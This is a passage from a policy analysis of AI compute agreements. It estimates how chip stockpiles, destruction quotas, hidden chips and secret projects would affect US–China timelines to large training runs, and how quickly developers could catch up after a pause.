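| 35% / 20% | 3.5 million | 2 million | 2.1 / 2.4 | 4.4 / 5.5 |
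| 80% / 8% | 8 million | 800,000 | 1.7 / 3.2 | 3.2 / 9.3 |
| 80% / 8%, then 90% destroyed | 800,000 | 80,000 | 3.2 / 9.3 | 9.3 / 66 |

The United States reaches 5e26 FLOP about ten days before China with the more even split, and a month and a half before China with the cold-storage split. In the cold-storage case, destroying 90% of both stocks increases the lead to six months, although the ratio of chips is still ten to one. While stocks are large, both countries spend most of the time on bring-up, which takes equally long for both. After deep cuts, the smaller country spends most of its time computing, which takes it ten times as long as the larger country because it has a tenth of the chips.

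A deal in which both sides destroy the same percentage of their chips therefore favours the country that starts with more, so China would have reason to ask for equal limits on how many chips each side keeps. China would also gain more from a miscount. If it hid 5% of its original stock and the United States hid nothing, a 90% cut would leave China with 120,000 chips in this example instead of 80,000. It would then reach 5e26 FLOP about three months sooner if the hidden chips were already running at month zero.

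The American lead in the second row also depends on the United States installing chips ten times as fast as China. If each country installed 250,000 a month, both would reach 5e26 FLOP at month three, and the United States would not pull ahead until a little after month four, when China's stockpile ran out.

From then on, a tenfold lead in compute equals about eight months of frontier progress on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, compared with two months for the 35-to-20 split. If AIs were doing the research, the AI Futures Project's estimate implies that the United States would progress five times as fast with ten times the compute. Forethought instead worries that China would by then have caught up on algorithms, because Plan A makes methods public, and that if nobody destroyed anything, it would also have most of the compute it needed to win a race.

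### Does a small secret project matter more when chips are scarce?

A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips does about 1e26 FLOP a month whether the rest of the world has 40 million chips or none. The dispute is over how much the cluster could achieve against other countries.

Someone who appears to belong to the AI Futures Project's team argued that a secret project would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A, where legal compute is plentiful. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million. After a global shutdown that dismantled the chip industry, a cluster of 100,000 chips might be the largest anywhere. This person imagined such a world in 2040. Talks on restarting AI are stuck, and a secret project that has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030 is a few years from automating AI research. They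 thought the comparison could go either way.

The critic who proposed dismantling the industry was less worried because governments that had destroyed their own lithography machines would be visibly serious, and so would probably bomb any secret project they found. The critic put the chance that spies would find such a project above 70%. The critic also understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, and the project couldn't replace them.

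The critic also pointed out that a strong model needs machines to act on its plans. If there were no large data centres or advanced robots, its owner would have to build both, and others would notice. Under Plan A, a robot industry would already be available, and the owner could try to move a few percent of the existing clusters out of reach and run the secret model on them. By this argument, abundant legal compute makes a secret project more dangerous, because the project could capture some of it.

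One respondent disputed the critic's assumption that frightened governments wouldn't cheat. In simple two-player models, each country gains power by building a somewhat stronger AI than would be best for both. If both countries fear AI, they agree on a lower limit but still have a reason to exceed it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

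A small project with good methods could probably train a useful model. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports an analysis by Unemployment Labs, a research organisation that looked for traces of particular chips in the published weights of Chinese models. The organisation estimated that five recent training runs together needed about 12,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (range 7,000 to 22,000), or roughly 28,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a third of the hidden cluster in the dispute. The estimate depends on assumptions about the runs' length and efficiency, and the traces show only which chips set the model's starting values, so other chips might have done much of the training.

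Keeping some chips would also help other governments catch up after they detect a hidden cluster. Suppose they discover one with 100,000 chips that has been running for a year. With a million sealed chips, they would overtake its total compute in less than five months in the base case. If they had to make new chips at 250,000 a month, they would need about ten months. If they had dismantled the factories, they could not catch up for a decade or more and would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or bombing. The critic accepts this and plans to rely on force.

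### Would developers catch up after a pause?

Destruction also affects how fast AI would advance if the agreement simply ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, uses "overhang" to mean how much leading developers could quickly improve their systems' capabilities if the rules allowed it. It considers whether a developer that stops making larger training runs for some years would later catch up to where it would have been, or only resume at its old rate. It puts the likely answer between the two, without specifying where.

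It is unclear how good a model trained in 2018 with GPT-4's training compute would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute alone explains most of the progress from 2018 to GPT-4, and a paused developer could recover quickly with enough chips. If it would have been much worse, the developer would first have to work through years of missing research. AI Impacts doubts that history offers a close comparison.

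It argues that full recovery is unlikely, partly because developers learn from each run. A run of 1e28 FLOP would go better if the same team had done one of 1e27 FLOP a year earlier. AI progress also brings revenue, investment, skilled staff, user data, and tools that speed up research, and a long pause would reduce all of these.

How much a state could recover depends on what happened to the chips. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, as in Epoch AI's trend, it would grow about 3,000-fold in five years, from roughly 1e27 FLOP to 3e30. If chip production stopped when the chips were sealed, even a stockpile of 40 million would need nearly seven years to do that much computing. With such a stockpile, developers could quickly return to the scale they had reached before the pause, using any methods found since, but they could not quickly match the scale they would have reached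 without the pause.

If the chips had been destroyed, a state would also have to rebuild its compute to the old scale. Using only new chips, produced at 50,000 a month, it would take just over a year to accumulate 1e27 FLOP, compared with three months using a sealed stockpile of 1.9 million chips. Under Plan A, by contrast, the number of chips keeps growing while the agreement holds back methods, so a state that left in the late 2030s could come closest to full recovery, or exceed it if it also used the forbidden methods.

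AI Impacts notes that an overhang does harm only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it. A limit on compute might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival's breakthrough. AI Impacts therefore suggests limits that rise gradually or rules that require large training runs to be tested for danger. If governments had destroyed the chips, compute would grow more gradually even after a sudden repeal, because factories would have to make new ones. The hidden chips would be an exception, because they would already be running.
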